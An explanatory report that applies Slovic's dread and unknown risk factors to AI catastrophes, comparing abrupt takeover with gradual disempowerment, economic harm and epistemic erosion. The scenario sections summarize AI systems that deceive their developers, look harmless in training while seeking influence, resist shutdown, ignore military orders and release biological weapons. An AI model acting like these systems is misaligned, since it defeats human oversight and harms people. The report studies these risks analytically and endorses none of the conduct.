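# Dread, suddenness and the perceived severity of sudden and gradual AI catastrophes

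## What are dread risk and unknown risk?

Risk perception is the branch of psychology that studies how people judge hazards. Since the 1970s, psychologists have found that the number of people a hazard kills explains only part of these judgments. People also respond to how much dread a hazard evokes and how well they think anyone understands it. The psychologist Paul Slovic named these two influences "dread risk" and "unknown risk". He and his colleagues worked mostly on technologies such as nuclear power and pesticides, but the same ideas bear on artificial intelligence. Some writers on AI safety fear an abrupt takeover, in which AI systems seize control from humans. Others fear gradual disempowerment, in which humans lose influence over the economy, culture and the state as AI replaces them. If dread shapes judgments of danger, people may judge the abrupt catastrophe worse even when the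 loss is the same.

### From Starr's question to the 1978 study

The research grew out of an engineering question: how safe is safe enough? In 1969 the engineer Chauncey Starr, in *Social Benefit versus Technological Risk*, proposed to answer it from historical data. Starr assumed that trial, error and later correction had already led society to acceptable balances between the benefits of technology and the accidental deaths it caused. An analyst could then infer the public's standards from the statistics. Economists call preferences inferred this way revealed preferences.

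According to *The Psychometric Study of Risk Perception*, by Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein, Starr concluded that the risk the public accepts from an activity grows roughly with the cube of its benefit. People would therefore accept about eight times the risk from an activity that is twice as beneficial. Starr also concluded that, for the same benefit, people accept about 1,000 times as much risk from voluntary activities such as skiing as from involuntary hazards such as food preservatives.

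All this assumes that people are content with the balance that history has produced. Baruch Fischhoff, Slovic, Sarah Lichtenstein and two colleagues doubted it, and in 1978 they published a study that asked people directly. Their 76 participants came from the League of Women Voters in Oregon, a civic organization, and included members' husbands. Participants judged 30 activities and technologies, from power mowers and skiing to surgery, handguns and nuclear power. Half of their judgments were that an activity should be safer, 40% that its risk was about right, and 10% that it could be riskier. On this evidence, people did not think that trial and error had struck the right balance, though the participants were not representative of the country.

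### The method step by step

The study became the model for the psychometric paradigm, a method in which people rate many hazards on many scales and researchers look for the factors behind the ratings. The original study's details are easiest to see in a close replication that Katherine Fox-Glassman and Elke Weber ran in 2013 with 75 Americans recruited online. The replication, published in *What makes risk acceptable?* (2016), kept the 30 hazards and nearly all of the original wording.

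One group of participants ranks the 30 hazards by overall risk. They give the least risky a 10 and score the rest in proportion, so a 20 means twice as risky. The researchers tell them to consider the risk of dying for everyone the activity affects, including coal miners in the case of electric power, and to ignore the benefits. A separate group judges only the benefits. Both groups then decide whether each risk is acceptable as it stands and, if not, how many times safer the activity would have to be.

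Participants next rate every hazard from 1 to 7 on nine characteristics. The table lists the nine scales and the average ratings that Fox-Glassman and Weber obtained for three of the hazards.

| Scale | A rating of 1 | A rating of 7 | Smoking | Commercial aviation | Nuclear power |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Voluntariness | voluntary | involuntary | 1.66 | 2.88 | 5.08 |
| Immediacy | immediate harm | delayed harm | 5.54 | 2.36 | 4.39 |
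| Known to those exposed | known precisely | not known | 1.79 | 2.63 | 3.59 |
| Known to science | known precisely | not known | 1.86 | 2.10 | 2.47 |
| Control | uncontrollable | controllable | 5.03 | 2.68 | 2.19 |
| Newness | new | old | 5.84 | 5.47 | 3.73 |
| Chronic or catastrophic | kills one at a time | kills many at once | 2.36 | 6.00 | 5.97 |
| Common or dread | people can think about it calmly | gut-level dread | 2.69 | 4.49 | 5.28 |
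| Severity of consequences | a mishap is certain not to kill | a mishap is certain to kill | 5.08 | 5.57 | 5.71 |

The researchers average each rating across participants, which hides disagreement between individuals. The result is a table with 30 rows, one for each hazard, and nine columns, one for each scale.

Some of the columns rise and fall together. In the 2013 data, the hazards that the people exposed to them understood least also tended to be the ones that science understood least, with a correlation of 0.85 (1 would mean perfect agreement and 0 no relation). Dread was correlated with the chance that a mishap kills (0.75) and with the tendency to kill many people at once (0.68). When two columns contain nearly the same information, one number can replace both.

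Factor analysis condenses all the columns together in this way. Both studies used a form in which the first factor is the weighted sum of the nine ratings that captures as much as possible of the variation between hazards. The second factor is another weighted sum, uncorrelated with the first, that captures as much as possible of the remaining variation. A scale's correlation with a factor is called its "loading", and the square of the loading is the share of the scale's variation that the factor accounts for. In 2013 the gut-dread scale had loadings of −0.20 on the first factor and 0.90 on the second. The squares are 0.04 and 0.81, so the two factors together account for 85% of the variation in dread ratings. Across all nine scales, two factors accounted for 80% of the variation in 1978 and 84% in 2013.

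Researchers name the factors by looking at which scales load heavily on each, and the names have changed. Fischhoff's team called its two factors "technological risk" and "severity". In their data the gut-dread scale loaded about equally on both (0.67 and 0.60), and the second factor mostly reflected how likely a mishap was to be fatal (0.91). By 2013 the second factor had fully become a dread factor. Dread, lack of control and many deaths at once all had loadings between 0.85 and 0.90 in absolute value, with fatality and involuntariness somewhat behind. Fox-Glassman and Weber suggest that round-the-clock news may have strengthened dread while growing knowledge weakened the other factor. This explanation is a guess because, as they note, neither sample was large enough to compare the two analyses statistically.

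### The two factors

Most later writers take the two factors from Slovic's review article *Perception of risk* (1987) in *Science*, which drew on a larger set of ratings, covering 81 hazards and 18 characteristics. The dread factor is a group of correlated ratings that includes how uncontrollable, dreaded, catastrophic, fatal and involuntary a risk is, and how unfairly it is distributed, with some people bearing the risk while others get the benefit. The unknown factor is a second such group, which includes how unobservable, new and delayed in effect a risk is, and how unknown it is to science and to the people exposed. Several studies also found a third factor, the number of people exposed, which has had much less attention.

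Researchers can plot hazards by their scores on the two factors, with dread on one axis and unknown risk on the other. Slovic and colleagues call such a plot a "cognitive map". Bicycles score low on both factors, since people know the danger and feel they can control it. Food coloring evokes little dread, but participants in 2013 thought its harms were delayed and poorly understood by those who eat it. The danger of commercial aviation is well understood, but it has the second-highest dread score of the 30 hazards. Nuclear power scored very high on both factors in the early studies. By 2013 it had dropped to tenth on the unknown factor, but its dread score remained high.

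The speed of a harm affects both factors, but in opposite directions. On the immediacy scale, delayed harm had a loading of 0.83 on the unknown factor and −0.18 on dread in 2013, so a hazard whose harm arrives years after exposure tends to score high on unknown. The chronic-or-catastrophic scale had a loading of 0.85 on dread and −0.18 on unknown, so a hazard that kills many people in one event tends to score high on dread. This second scale also combines size with speed. Its ends are killing people continually, one at a time, and killing large numbers at once, so a slow process with an enormous total has no natural place on it. Smoking has an average rating of 2.36, which is near the chronic end, regardless of how many people it kills.

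The dread factor predicts how risky people think a hazard is much better than the unknown factor does. Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein (1985), in *Behavioral Decision Theory Perspectives on Protective Behavior*, report that the higher a hazard scores on dread, the higher laypeople rate its risk, the more they want that risk reduced, and the more they favor strict regulation. Scores on the unknown factor correlated little with perceived risk.

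In the replication, dread again raised perceived risk, but a high score on the unknown factor lowered it by about as much. Together, the two factors accounted for 60% of the variation in perceived risk. The hazards that people rated riskiest in 2013 included handguns, smoking and police work, whose dangers are well known. When Fox-Glassman and Weber replaced the two factors with all nine scales, newer hazards were rated riskier, and the separate effect of dread was no longer statistically significant. With only 30 hazards and nine overlapping scales, such an analysis cannot reliably separate the effects of closely related scales. Still, newness and ignorance had opposite relations to perceived risk even though they load on the same factor, which suggests caution about the common claim that people fear whatever is unfamiliar.

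### Why experts and laypeople disagreed about nuclear power

In the late 1970s the same team extended the rating task to other groups. Their article *Rating the Risks* compares League members, college students, members of a community organization named the Active Club, and experts. League members and students ranked nuclear power as the riskiest of the 30 items, while the Active Club ranked it eighth and the experts 20th. But the experts judged electric power, surgery, swimming and X-rays riskier than the lay groups did.

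To find out what each group meant by "risk", the researchers collected technical estimates of yearly deaths, which existed for 25 of the 30 items. The experts' ratings followed these estimates so closely that the researchers concluded the experts treated risk and yearly deaths as the same thing. Lay ratings correlated only moderately with the estimates.

When researchers asked laypeople to estimate yearly deaths, their answers were somewhat like the technical estimates, so ignorance of the figures was not the main reason. Their risk ratings did not closely follow even their own estimates, because they counted more than yearly deaths as risk. For League members and students, four quantities together predicted the risk ratings almost perfectly: dread, the chance that a mishap kills, expected deaths in an ordinary year, and expected deaths in a disastrous year. None of the nine characteristics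 was related to the experts' ratings.

Expectations of a disastrous year mattered most for nuclear power. Its opponents knew that it had killed few people so far. But almost 40% of respondents expected more than 10,000 deaths if the next year was disastrous, and over a quarter expected 100,000. The Reactor Safety Study, the main technical assessment of the time, estimated that the worst credible accident would cause 3,300 prompt deaths and had about a one in two million chance of happening in the coming year. *Rating the Risks* concludes that the potential for disaster explains much or all of the gap between nuclear power's perceived risk and its death toll, but plays only a small role for most of the other items.

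This dispute is partly about facts and partly about what should count. If the Reactor Safety Study was right, many laypeople greatly overestimated the worst case, although the technical estimates for nuclear plants rested on uncertain inferences about processes that nobody fully understood. But a person who accepts every figure in the study may still think that a technology capable of killing thousands in a day deserves more caution than its average yearly death toll suggests, and better statistics would not settle that. In their account of the method, Slovic and colleagues similarly suggest that some conflicts over risk arise because experts and laypeople define risk differently.

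### Probability, severity, perceived risk and worry

Everyday talk about risk runs together several things that a comparison of sudden and gradual catastrophes has to keep apart. Decision theory, the formal study of rational choice, separates two of them. It values an action A by its expected utility:

EU(A) = P(E₁) × U(X₁) + P(E₂) × U(X₂) + … + P(Eₙ) × U(Xₙ)

Here P(E₁) is the probability of a possible event, U(X₁) is how good or bad its consequence would be, and the sum runs over all the possibilities. The U terms cover severity, which is how bad an outcome would be if it happened, however likely it is. *Understanding Hazards and Risks*, a chapter published by the US National Academies, points out that most measures of risk merge probability and severity.

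Perceived risk, which participants scale upward from 10, merges several considerations into one number. A high number for motorcycles may reflect how often riders crash, how severe the crashes are, how many people ride, or some other feeling about motorcycles. Perceived risk also differs from the wish to see a risk reduced. Handguns had the highest perceived risk in the 2013 study, at 77, yet on average participants judged that level roughly acceptable. They wanted motor vehicles, with a perceived risk of 50, to be several times safer.

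Worry is different again, because it is how much a hazard occupies someone's thoughts and feelings. Research on flood insurance shows that people can worry little about a hazard even if they would consider it severe. In laboratory experiments, people preferred to insure against likely small losses and tended to refuse insurance against unlikely large ones. When asked why, both these participants and homeowners in field surveys showed what Slovic and colleagues describe as a disinclination to worry about low-probability hazards. Slovic and colleagues think this is understandable, since people have a limited capacity for concern and could not function if they worried about every remote threat.

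A "100-year flood" has a 1% chance of happening in any one year and a 22% chance of happening at least once in 25 years. In the experiments, a longer time frame like this made people more concerned about the hazard, although a flood would do no more damage.

These distinctions limit what the psychometric findings can show about sudden and gradual catastrophes. The studies show that dread goes with high perceived risk, but not whether it also raises *perceived severity*, meaning how bad people judge an outcome to be if it happens. A dreaded hazard might merely seem more likely. The "severity of consequences" scale does not settle this, because people use it to rate how likely a mishap is to be fatal. A fall sure to kill one climber and a dam failure sure to kill a thousand people would both get a 7. Slovic and colleagues did have people judge the seriousness of particular accidents, but those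 judgments depended partly on what an accident suggested about future ones.

Slovic uses the phrase "dread risk" for a factor, a statistical summary of many correlated ratings, while other authors use it for a kind of event that happens rarely and kills many people at once. The two often coincide, as in a plane crash, but not always. Participants in 2013 rated surgery slightly higher on gut-level dread than commercial aviation (4.58 against 4.49), although on a separate scale they placed surgery near the chronic end (2.28) and aviation near the catastrophic end (6.00). This report therefore uses *dread factor* and *unknown factor* for the two groups of correlated ratings. A *mass-loss event* is a rare event that kills or harms many people at once, and a *continuous risk*, such as smoking, does its harm in small amounts over a long time.

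## Which AI catastrophes would be sudden and which gradual?

No AI catastrophe has happened, so a comparison of sudden and gradual ones has to start from scenarios rather than from long records of deaths, like those for aviation and smoking. Four scenarios are common in writing on AI risk: an abrupt takeover, gradual disempowerment, economic harm spread over many people and years, and *epistemic erosion*, a slow decline in a society's ability to tell what is true and to agree on it.

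### Decisive and accumulative risk

In *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, the philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh (2024) distinguishes two routes to an existential catastrophe, meaning human extinction or a decline from which humanity cannot recover. On the *decisive* hypothesis, an abrupt, large-scale event causes the catastrophe. A standard example is Nick Bostrom's thought experiment about a superintelligent AI whose only goal is to make paperclips. To make as many as possible, it would have reason to gather resources and stop humans from switching it off, and each gain in computing power would make the next one easier. On the *accumulative* hypothesis, many smaller AI disruptions weaken society over time "until a triggering event causes unrecoverable collapse".

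The decisive route begins with one system that can reach almost every part of society, while the accumulative route begins with many systems that each disturb only some parts, such as financial markets or public debate. These disturbances then reinforce one another. Society may partly recover from each one, but it becomes less able to correct itself.

Kasirzadeh illustrates an accumulative catastrophe with a scenario set in 2040. Automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025, fabricated media have made rational public debate almost impossible, and criminals routinely break into internet-connected household devices. Society still functions until an AI-driven cyberattack hits power grids on three continents. The blackouts bring down financial markets that were already unstable, distrust makes it harder to restore order, and regional conflicts grow into larger wars.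 Presumably the same attack would do much less damage to a healthier society. The weakening takes more than a decade, but the worst of the harm comes in the final collapse, so an accumulative catastrophe develops gradually but ends suddenly.

Chin (2025), in *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks*, gives a small historical parallel, the "Flash Crash" of 6 May 2010, when one very large order and the automated selling that followed erased almost $1 trillion from the US stock market. The crash took minutes, but the shift to high-speed automated trading that made it possible had taken years. Unlike the society in Kasirzadeh's scenario, the market rebounded within half an hour.

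The accumulative hypothesis is weakest on whether humanity could recover from a collapse. Past civilizations have collapsed without ending humanity. Kasirzadeh answers that today's societies are so tightly connected that a local failure can spread worldwide, as COVID-19 did. That makes a global collapse more plausible, but it does not show that the collapse would be permanent, since societies can recover from a worldwide shock.

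### Abrupt takeover

AI 2027, a scenario that a group of forecasters published in April 2025, is one of the most detailed accounts of an abrupt takeover. It has two endings, and the takeover comes in the one where companies and governments keep racing. A fictional American company, OpenBrain, depends on an AI system named Agent-4 for its research. The company's safety researchers find signs that Agent-4 is working against them, and in October 2027 a whistleblower leaks their memo to the press. But a Chinese competitor is only two months behind, and a committee of company and government representatives votes 6–4 to keep using the system.

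Agent-4 then designs a successor, Agent-5, whose goal is to make the world safe for Agent-4. Senior officials start relying on Agent-5's advice. December 2027 is probably the last month when humans have any plausible chance of controlling their future, though hardly anyone realizes it. The next two years are prosperous. Governments pay displaced workers generously, new medicines cure most diseases, and people become more trusting each week that passes without a betrayal. Meanwhile, robots build factories that build more robots. In mid-2030 the AI then in control releases biological weapons that silently infect almost everyone, then triggers them with a chemical spray. Most people die within hours, and drones kill the survivors.

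The scenario's catastrophe is a single event whose victims are nearly all of humanity. The order of events matters more than the dates. According to the AI Futures Project's *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?*, a later scenario from the same team, 2027 was the team's single most likely year for superhuman AI, not its median forecast, and much the same could happen in 2030 or 2035. In a 2026 timelines update on uplift and revenue, the forecasters estimated that real AI progress was at about 70–90% of the scenario's pace. This estimate is evidence about how fast AI is improving, but the scenario's depiction of an advanced system turning on people is still conjecture.

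### Gradual disempowerment

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes how humans could lose control without a hostile AI or a coordinated seizure of power. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues argue that institutions serve people partly because people steer them on purpose, by voting, going on strike or choosing what to buy, and partly because institutions need people. Companies need workers, who spend their wages as customers, and governments need taxpayers, soldiers and officials. In the United States, about 60% of GDP goes to pay for labor, and consumer spending makes up about 70%.

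AI could end the dependence of companies and states on people. If AI systems become better and cheaper than people at most work, including management and investment decisions, a company that insists on human judgment would lose business to competitors that do not. A state that relies on human officials and soldiers would risk falling behind its rivals. As companies replaced workers, wages would stop being households' main source of income, strikes would lose their force, and human customers would have less influence over what companies produce.

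A government that draws most of its revenue from AI companies has less reason to educate its citizens or listen to them. Human police officers and soldiers can refuse orders, and rulers have to keep them loyal. Automated forces would remove both limits. Culture has also depended on people, because a belief that badly damaged the communities holding it tended to die out with them. AI systems that create and pass on ideas could keep such a belief alive without human believers.

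Kulveit and colleagues think that relying on a healthy institution to correct a failing one could backfire. For example, if the state taxes AI companies and distributes the money, households keep an income but depend on a government that no longer depends on them. Companies can also spend their growing profits on lobbying and shaping public opinion, which helps them replace even more people.

In the milder outcome, *relative disempowerment*, people may stay wealthy while their share of decisions shrinks, and a booming economy may hide the change. In *absolute disempowerment*, AI-run businesses outbid people for land, energy and raw materials until many cannot afford necessities. The process eventually harms people everywhere and could end in extinction, but the loss is too gradual to assign to a particular day.

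The strongest historical evidence that governments are more responsive to people when they need them comes from "rentier states", which live on income such as oil revenue and tend to be less accountable to their citizens. But oil states still need human soldiers and administrators, so they cannot show what a state would do if it needed almost nobody. The argument also depends on AI replacing people in nearly all kinds of work. If some essential tasks still required people, at least those people would keep some bargaining power.

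Chin uses the term "gradual loss of control" for two different patterns. Chin's definition, like Kasirzadeh's, includes a critical event that triggers the catastrophe, so this pattern ends suddenly. But the pathway Chin maps out follows Kulveit and colleagues. In it, people lose their jobs and eventually cannot afford to survive, which need not happen suddenly.

A takeover can also be gradual. Eisenpress (2024), in *Gradual AI Disempowerment*, describes companies and political parties that hand decisions to AI systems because their competitors do, while the systems gather power because it helps them reach their goals. Eisenpress compares this to Hitler and Putin, who came to power through democratic processes and then removed the checks on it step by step. The AI systems in AI 2027 also seek power, but in Eisenpress's scenario there is no single dramatic moment.

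### Christiano's slow and fast failures

Several of these ideas appeared together in an earlier essay, *What failure looks like*, by the AI researcher Paul Christiano (2019). He doubted the stereotypical picture of a malicious AI that surprises its creators and quickly overpowers humanity, and described two other failures, one slow and one fast.

The slow failure happens because some goals are easier to measure than others. It is easier to test whether a message persuaded someone than whether it helped them find the truth, and easier to count reported crimes than to know how many crimes the police prevented. Machine learning can try a huge number of strategies to meet a measurable target. As it outperforms human reasoning, meeting these targets increasingly fails to give people what they wanted. Police forces, for instance, might improve their figures by suppressing complaints and hiding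 their failures. People would get richer for a while, and informed observers would disagree about whether things were going well. Christiano thinks most people may never agree that something has gone wrong.

The fast failure comes from AI systems that seek influence. Such systems could do well in training, because doing what their developers reward is a good way to gain influence later. As long as humans could still recover from a widespread failure, these systems would make themselves useful and look harmless. Once society depended too heavily on automation to recover, a war, natural disaster or cyberattack could set off a chain of failures. The systems would then have more to gain from securing influence in the aftermath than from cooperating.

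The slow failure creates the conditions for the fast one, because people come to depend on useful systems as they spread, and that dependence makes a breakdown unrecoverable. Kasirzadeh's collapse also needs a trigger, but not influence-seeking AI systems. Christiano also allows for a quieter ending, in which military leaders issue an order, the automated forces ignore it, and any attempt to respond fails in the same way. Humans would suddenly discover that they had lost control, perhaps long after it happened and without any destruction.

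### Economic harm and epistemic erosion

The other two scenarios appear in this literature mostly as stages of something worse, but each could happen without leading to a collapse or to a loss of human control. In the economic scenario, AI lowers wages and eliminates jobs faster than people can find new ones. Kasirzadeh describes a severe version set in 2040, as a thought experiment rather than a forecast. Workers have no time to retrain, few new jobs appear, corporate resistance to taxes keeps basic-income payments too small, and the richest 0.1% control more than 70% of global wealth. Workers in middle-skilled services would be especially exposed to the harm, while the owners of AI companies would be better off.

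The economic scenario consists of a very large number of separate dismissals, with no defining event. Its speed depends largely on how quickly businesses adopt AI. The blog Astral Codex Ten's *My AI Opinions* defines a "diffusion gap" as the time between the arrival of AI that could do 90% of knowledge-work jobs and the time when AI actually does half of them. The author sees a 25% chance that the gap is shorter than three years and a 50% chance that it is shorter than ten. The same job losses could therefore take a few years, or a decade or more. Wages may not decline steadily either. In a simplified model by Kulveit and colleagues, wages rise at first as automation spreads and then collapse before machines can do everything.

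Epistemic erosion is harder to observe. In Kasirzadeh's scenario, people can no longer distinguish fabricated documents and recordings from real ones, and convincing imitations of friends and relatives make even private messages unreliable. Kulveit and colleagues point out that societies have slowly learned to recognize spam, online propaganda and other misuses of new technology, but they worry that AI could produce new forms of manipulation faster than people learn to resist them.

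This harm would reach everyone who depends on shared knowledge, including people who never use AI. Much of it would be indirect, through the decisions of misinformed voters and officials. A faked video might become famous, but it would be one incident in a long decline. Neither Kasirzadeh nor Kulveit and colleagues estimate how long the decline would take, and a society would not necessarily be able to reverse it just because it was slow.

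### Four meanings of "sudden"

Chin compares catastrophic AI risks on seven dimensions, and speed is not one of them. The main contrast that Chin draws between sudden and gradual loss of control is that one AI causes the first by a direct path, while the second arises from many agents whose actions interact. Such differences in cause often go with differences in timing, but "sudden" can refer to at least four properties of the timing itself:

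- *Speed of onset* is how quickly conditions change from normal to catastrophic.
- *Concentration of harm* is how much of the total harm falls within a short period.
- *Delay* is the time between the cause and the harm.
- *Length of warning* is the time between the first clear sign of danger and the point after which people can no longer prevent the outcome.

A catastrophe can be sudden in one of these ways and slow in another. Chin's historical parallel for a sudden AI takeover is the military coup in Chile on 11 September 1973. The army overthrew the government in a day, but the harm was spread over the next 17 years of dictatorship, during which the regime reportedly tortured tens of thousands of people. Another of Chin's examples, the chemicals in refrigerators and air conditioners that damaged the ozone layer, combined a long delay with a useful warning. Scientists proposed in 1974 that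 these chemicals might destroy ozone, and in 1987 governments signed an agreement to phase them out. The nine psychometric scales cover delay and, in part, concentration, but not warning.

Kokotajlo (2020), in *The date of AI Takeover is not the day the AI takes over*, argues that the date that matters is the point of no return, when people who want to reduce the danger lose most of their ability to do so. The warning period could therefore end years before any AI has political control. In one of his examples, a company has built a superhuman AI that nobody knows how to make safe. The company has not yet released it, but competitors will soon release their own and there is no time to convince them of the danger. In another, AI is still weak at everything except persuasion, but persuasion tools have eroded public debate so badly that governments cannot take the risk seriously, which would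 settle the outcome before a takeover had begun.

Kokotajlo's argument also separates "decisive" from "abrupt", two ideas that Kasirzadeh's first hypothesis combines. Kasirzadeh cites the philosopher Toby Ord, who describes an existential catastrophe as a single decisive event, "the point where we failed". But Kokotajlo quotes Ord as saying that humanity might pass such a point with climate change well before the harm arrives, because the effects are long delayed. A decisive moment can therefore go unnoticed during a slow process.

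AI 2027, which Kokotajlo later co-wrote, shows how much the four properties can differ within one scenario. Nearly all the deaths come within hours, so the harm is extremely concentrated. They come more than two and a half years after the committee decides to keep using Agent-4, and the preparations go unseen during that time. The useful warning lasts only about two months, from the leaked memo in October 2027 to the last real chance of control in December. The catastrophe is very sudden if it means the mass death, but it takes a few months if it means the loss of control, which most people live through without noticing.

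This also narrows the gap between "abrupt" and "gradual". Kulveit and colleagues give no timetable for disempowerment, but they quote the researcher Andrew Critch, who thinks a gradual handover ending in extinction would most likely happen between 2030 and 2040, with the last people dying in the following decade. On these dates, the gradual catastrophe might take ten or twenty years, and the abrupt one nearly three years, counted from the decision that made it possible.

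The table compares the four scenarios. Its entries for takeover follow AI 2027, and the others are rough judgments based on the accounts above. If any of the three slower scenarios ended in the kind of collapse that Kasirzadeh describes, its harm would become much more concentrated and a single event would mark it.

| Scenario | Speed of onset | Concentration of harm | Delay between cause and harm | Length of warning | Marking event |
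|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abrupt AI takeover | Months for the loss of control, hours for the deaths | Very high | More than two and a half years | About two months | Release of biological weapons |
| Gradual disempowerment | Years to decades | Low | Years, perhaps with rising wealth at first | Long, but the signs are ambiguous | None |
| Spread-out economic harm | A few years to decades | Low for society, high for a person who loses a job | Short for dismissed workers, longer where wages rise before they fall | Long, with visible job losses | None |
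| Epistemic erosion | Probably years | Low | Varies, since bad decisions may follow much later | Possibly long, but the signs are hard to recognize | None |

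## How do these scenarios score on dread and unknown risk?

No published study appears to have asked people to rate AI catastrophes on the scales behind the dread and unknown factors. Two surveys that apply the psychometric tradition to AI come fairly close. *Mapping Public Perception of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) examines the public's views, and *Perception Gaps in Risk, Benefit, and Value Between Experts and Public* (2024) compares the public with academic AI experts. Both focus on how people weigh AI's risks against its benefits, rather than on what makes an AI catastrophe seem dreadful or unfamiliar. For now, predictions about the four scenarios have to rely on their features and on data about other hazards.

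### A trial scoring

The scores in the table below are the author's own judgments, not data. They run from 1 to 7, and a higher score always means more of the characteristic. The table includes eight of the nine scales from the 1978 study and three characteristics from Slovic's later work: unfair distribution, threat to future generations, and how hard the harm is to observe. It omits the ninth scale, gut-level dread, because only raters can report that feeling. The takeover scenario is the one in AI 2027, and the three slower scenarios do not end in a sudden collapse.

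| Characteristic (author's scoring) | Factor | Abrupt takeover | Gradual disempowerment | Spread-out economic harm | Epistemic erosion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uncontrollable | Dread | 7 | 6 | 5 | 5 |
| Kills or harms many at once | Dread | 7 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Fatal | Dread | 7 | 4 | 2 | 2 |
| Involuntary | Dread | 7 | 5 | 6 | 5 |
| Unfairly distributed | Dread | 4 | 5 | 7 | 3 |
| Threatens future generations | Dread | 7 | 7 | 3 | 5 |
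| Average of the dread scores | | 6.5 | 4.8 | 4.2 | 3.7 |
| Hard to observe | Unknown | 6 | 6 | 2 | 6 |
| New | Unknown | 6 | 6 | 3 | 4 |
| Delayed | Unknown | 3 | 6 | 3 | 6 |
| Unknown to those exposed | Unknown | 6 | 6 | 3 | 6 |
| Unknown to science | Unknown | 6 | 6 | 3 | 5 |
| Average of the unknown scores | | 5.4 | 6.0 | 2.8 | 5.4 |

The takeover gets the maximum score on almost every dread characteristic, since no skill or care would protect anyone from a weapon that has already infected nearly everybody. It scores lower on unfairness because the people who ran the AI race die along with everyone else. Economic harm is the most unfair of the four scenarios, since the owners of AI companies gain from it. It also scores lowest on unknown risk, because lost jobs are easy to see and people have been losing jobs to machines since the Industrial Revolution.

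Some scores are compromises. Gradual disempowerment scores 4 for fatality because it could either leave people wealthy or end in extinction. The takeover scores 3 for delay because people would die soon after the attack but years after the decision that led to it. A rater who thought only of the attack would give it a 1.

The original scales also fit the slower scenarios badly. Psychologists designed them for hazards that kill or injure people, and losing a job or believing something false does neither. The slower scenarios therefore get lower dread scores partly because they are less deadly, regardless of their speed.

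### Suddenness affects both factors

Popular accounts often don't separate suddenness from a hazard's other features. According to Nieman Reports' *Understanding Factors of Risk Perception*, people fear hazards that can kill many people "suddenly and violently and all in one place", such as plane crashes, more than heart disease. This description combines the number of deaths with their speed, violence and location.

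The psychometric paradigm counts killing many people at once toward dread and delayed effects toward unknown risk. A catastrophe that comes on quickly and kills many people at once should therefore score high on dread, while a slow one with delayed effects should score high on unknown risk. So the paradigm does not simply predict that sudden harms will seem worse.

In the trial scoring, the takeover scores 10 points more than gradual disempowerment across the six dread characteristics. Killing many at once accounts for 5 of those points and fatality for 3. If disempowerment also ended in extinction, its fatality score would rise to 7 and its dread average to 5.3, still well below the takeover's 6.5. On unknown risk, disempowerment scores 3 points more, all from delay. The two score the same on the other unknown characteristics because neither has happened and scientists understand both poorly.

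The two timing scales are only weakly related. In Fox-Glassman and Weber's data, hazards that kill many at once tended to have less delayed effects, but the correlation (−0.34) was not statistically significant. All four combinations occur. Participants thought that commercial aviation kills many at once and without delay, that skiing kills one person at a time and without delay, and that X-rays harm people one at a time and much later. They rated nuclear power high for killing many at once (5.97) and fairly high for delay (4.39), presumably because an accident can cause cancers years afterward. An AI takeover that people trace back to decisions made years earlier would resemble nuclear power in this respect.

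The split was less clear in 1978. Killing many people at once loaded on both factors, at 0.62 on the first, which also included newness and delay, and 0.55 on the second, the severity factor. Delay loaded at 0.70 on the first and −0.45 on the second, so delayed harm was already separate from severity.

### From dread to perceived risk

In the early studies, perceived risk rose with the dread factor and hardly depended on the unknown factor. On that evidence, people would probably rate the takeover as riskiest, followed by gradual disempowerment, economic harm and epistemic erosion. Disempowerment and epistemic erosion score high on the unknown factor, but this would do little to offset their lower dread scores.

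The 2013 data lead to a different ranking. Fox-Glassman and Weber fitted this equation to their 30 hazards:

perceived risk = 35.3 − 4.48 × (unknown score) + 4.36 × (dread score)

A hazard that is average on both factors scores zero on each, so its perceived risk is 35.3. The two weights are nearly equal and opposite, so subtracting each scenario's unknown average from its dread average gives a rough comparison. The results are 1.1 for the takeover, −1.2 for gradual disempowerment, 1.4 for economic harm and −1.7 for epistemic erosion. Economic harm now ranks about level with the takeover because people know what the danger is, which is also why handguns and smoking had high risk ratings in 2013. The averages are not true factor scores, and changing two or three of the trial scores by a point would reverse the order of the top two. The gap between those two and the other scenarios is much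 larger.

The equation may not apply to AI catastrophes. On the scale for how little science knows, the 30 hazards ranged from 1.86 for smoking to 3.23 for food coloring, so a scenario rated 6 would be far outside that range. People may also respond differently to scientific uncertainty about AI. Someone who knows little about food coloring may assume it is harmless, but scientists' disagreement about whether AI could kill everyone is unlikely to reassure them.

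There is also little direct evidence that timing raises perceived risk. When Fox-Glassman and Weber used all nine scales to predict perceived risk, a one-point move added 2.3 points if it was toward killing many at once and 1.4 if it was toward delay. Neither effect was statistically significant. By comparison, a one-point move toward involuntary exposure added 10.2 points.

*Perceived Risk, Dread, and Benefits* (Gregory and Mendelsohn, 1993) found that a hazard's potential to kill many people at once is related to dread but not to higher perceived risk. The study reanalyzed ratings that Slovic, Lichtenstein and Fischhoff had collected from 175 people, comparing average scores across 84 products, technologies and activities. It estimated how strongly each characteristic predicts dread and perceived risk when the others stay constant. The standardized coefficients give the expected change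 in dread or perceived risk, in standard deviations, when a characteristic rises by one standard deviation.

| Characteristic | Effect on dread | Effect on perceived risk |
|---|---|---|
| Threat to future generations | 0.57 | 0.77 |
| Kills many at once | 0.21 | −0.10 (not significant) |
| Expected deaths in an average year | 0.05 (not significant) | 0.37 |
| Personal benefit | −0.38 | −0.19 |
| Economic benefit | −0.28 | −0.14 |

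People dreaded hazards that can kill many at once, but did not rate them as riskier overall. Gregory and Mendelsohn suggest that this is because several of the hazards with the highest perceived risk, such as smoking and alcohol, mainly harm the people who use them. Expected deaths were clearly related to perceived risk but almost unrelated to dread. An abrupt takeover could therefore be the most dreaded AI scenario without being rated the riskiest.

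Threat to future generations had the largest coefficient for both outcomes. If humans permanently lost control, future generations would have none, whether the loss took a day or thirty years. If people realized this, the gap between takeover and disempowerment should be smaller than the timing scales imply. But people may not realize it, because a slow process may look as though someone could still stop it.

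The findings on delay are hard to interpret. Gregory and Mendelsohn write that more immediate harms evoke more dread. But their scale ran from immediate to delayed, and its positive coefficient (0.37) would mean that delayed harms evoke more dread. When they regrouped the ratings into three levels, the coefficient fell to 0.10 and was no longer significant.

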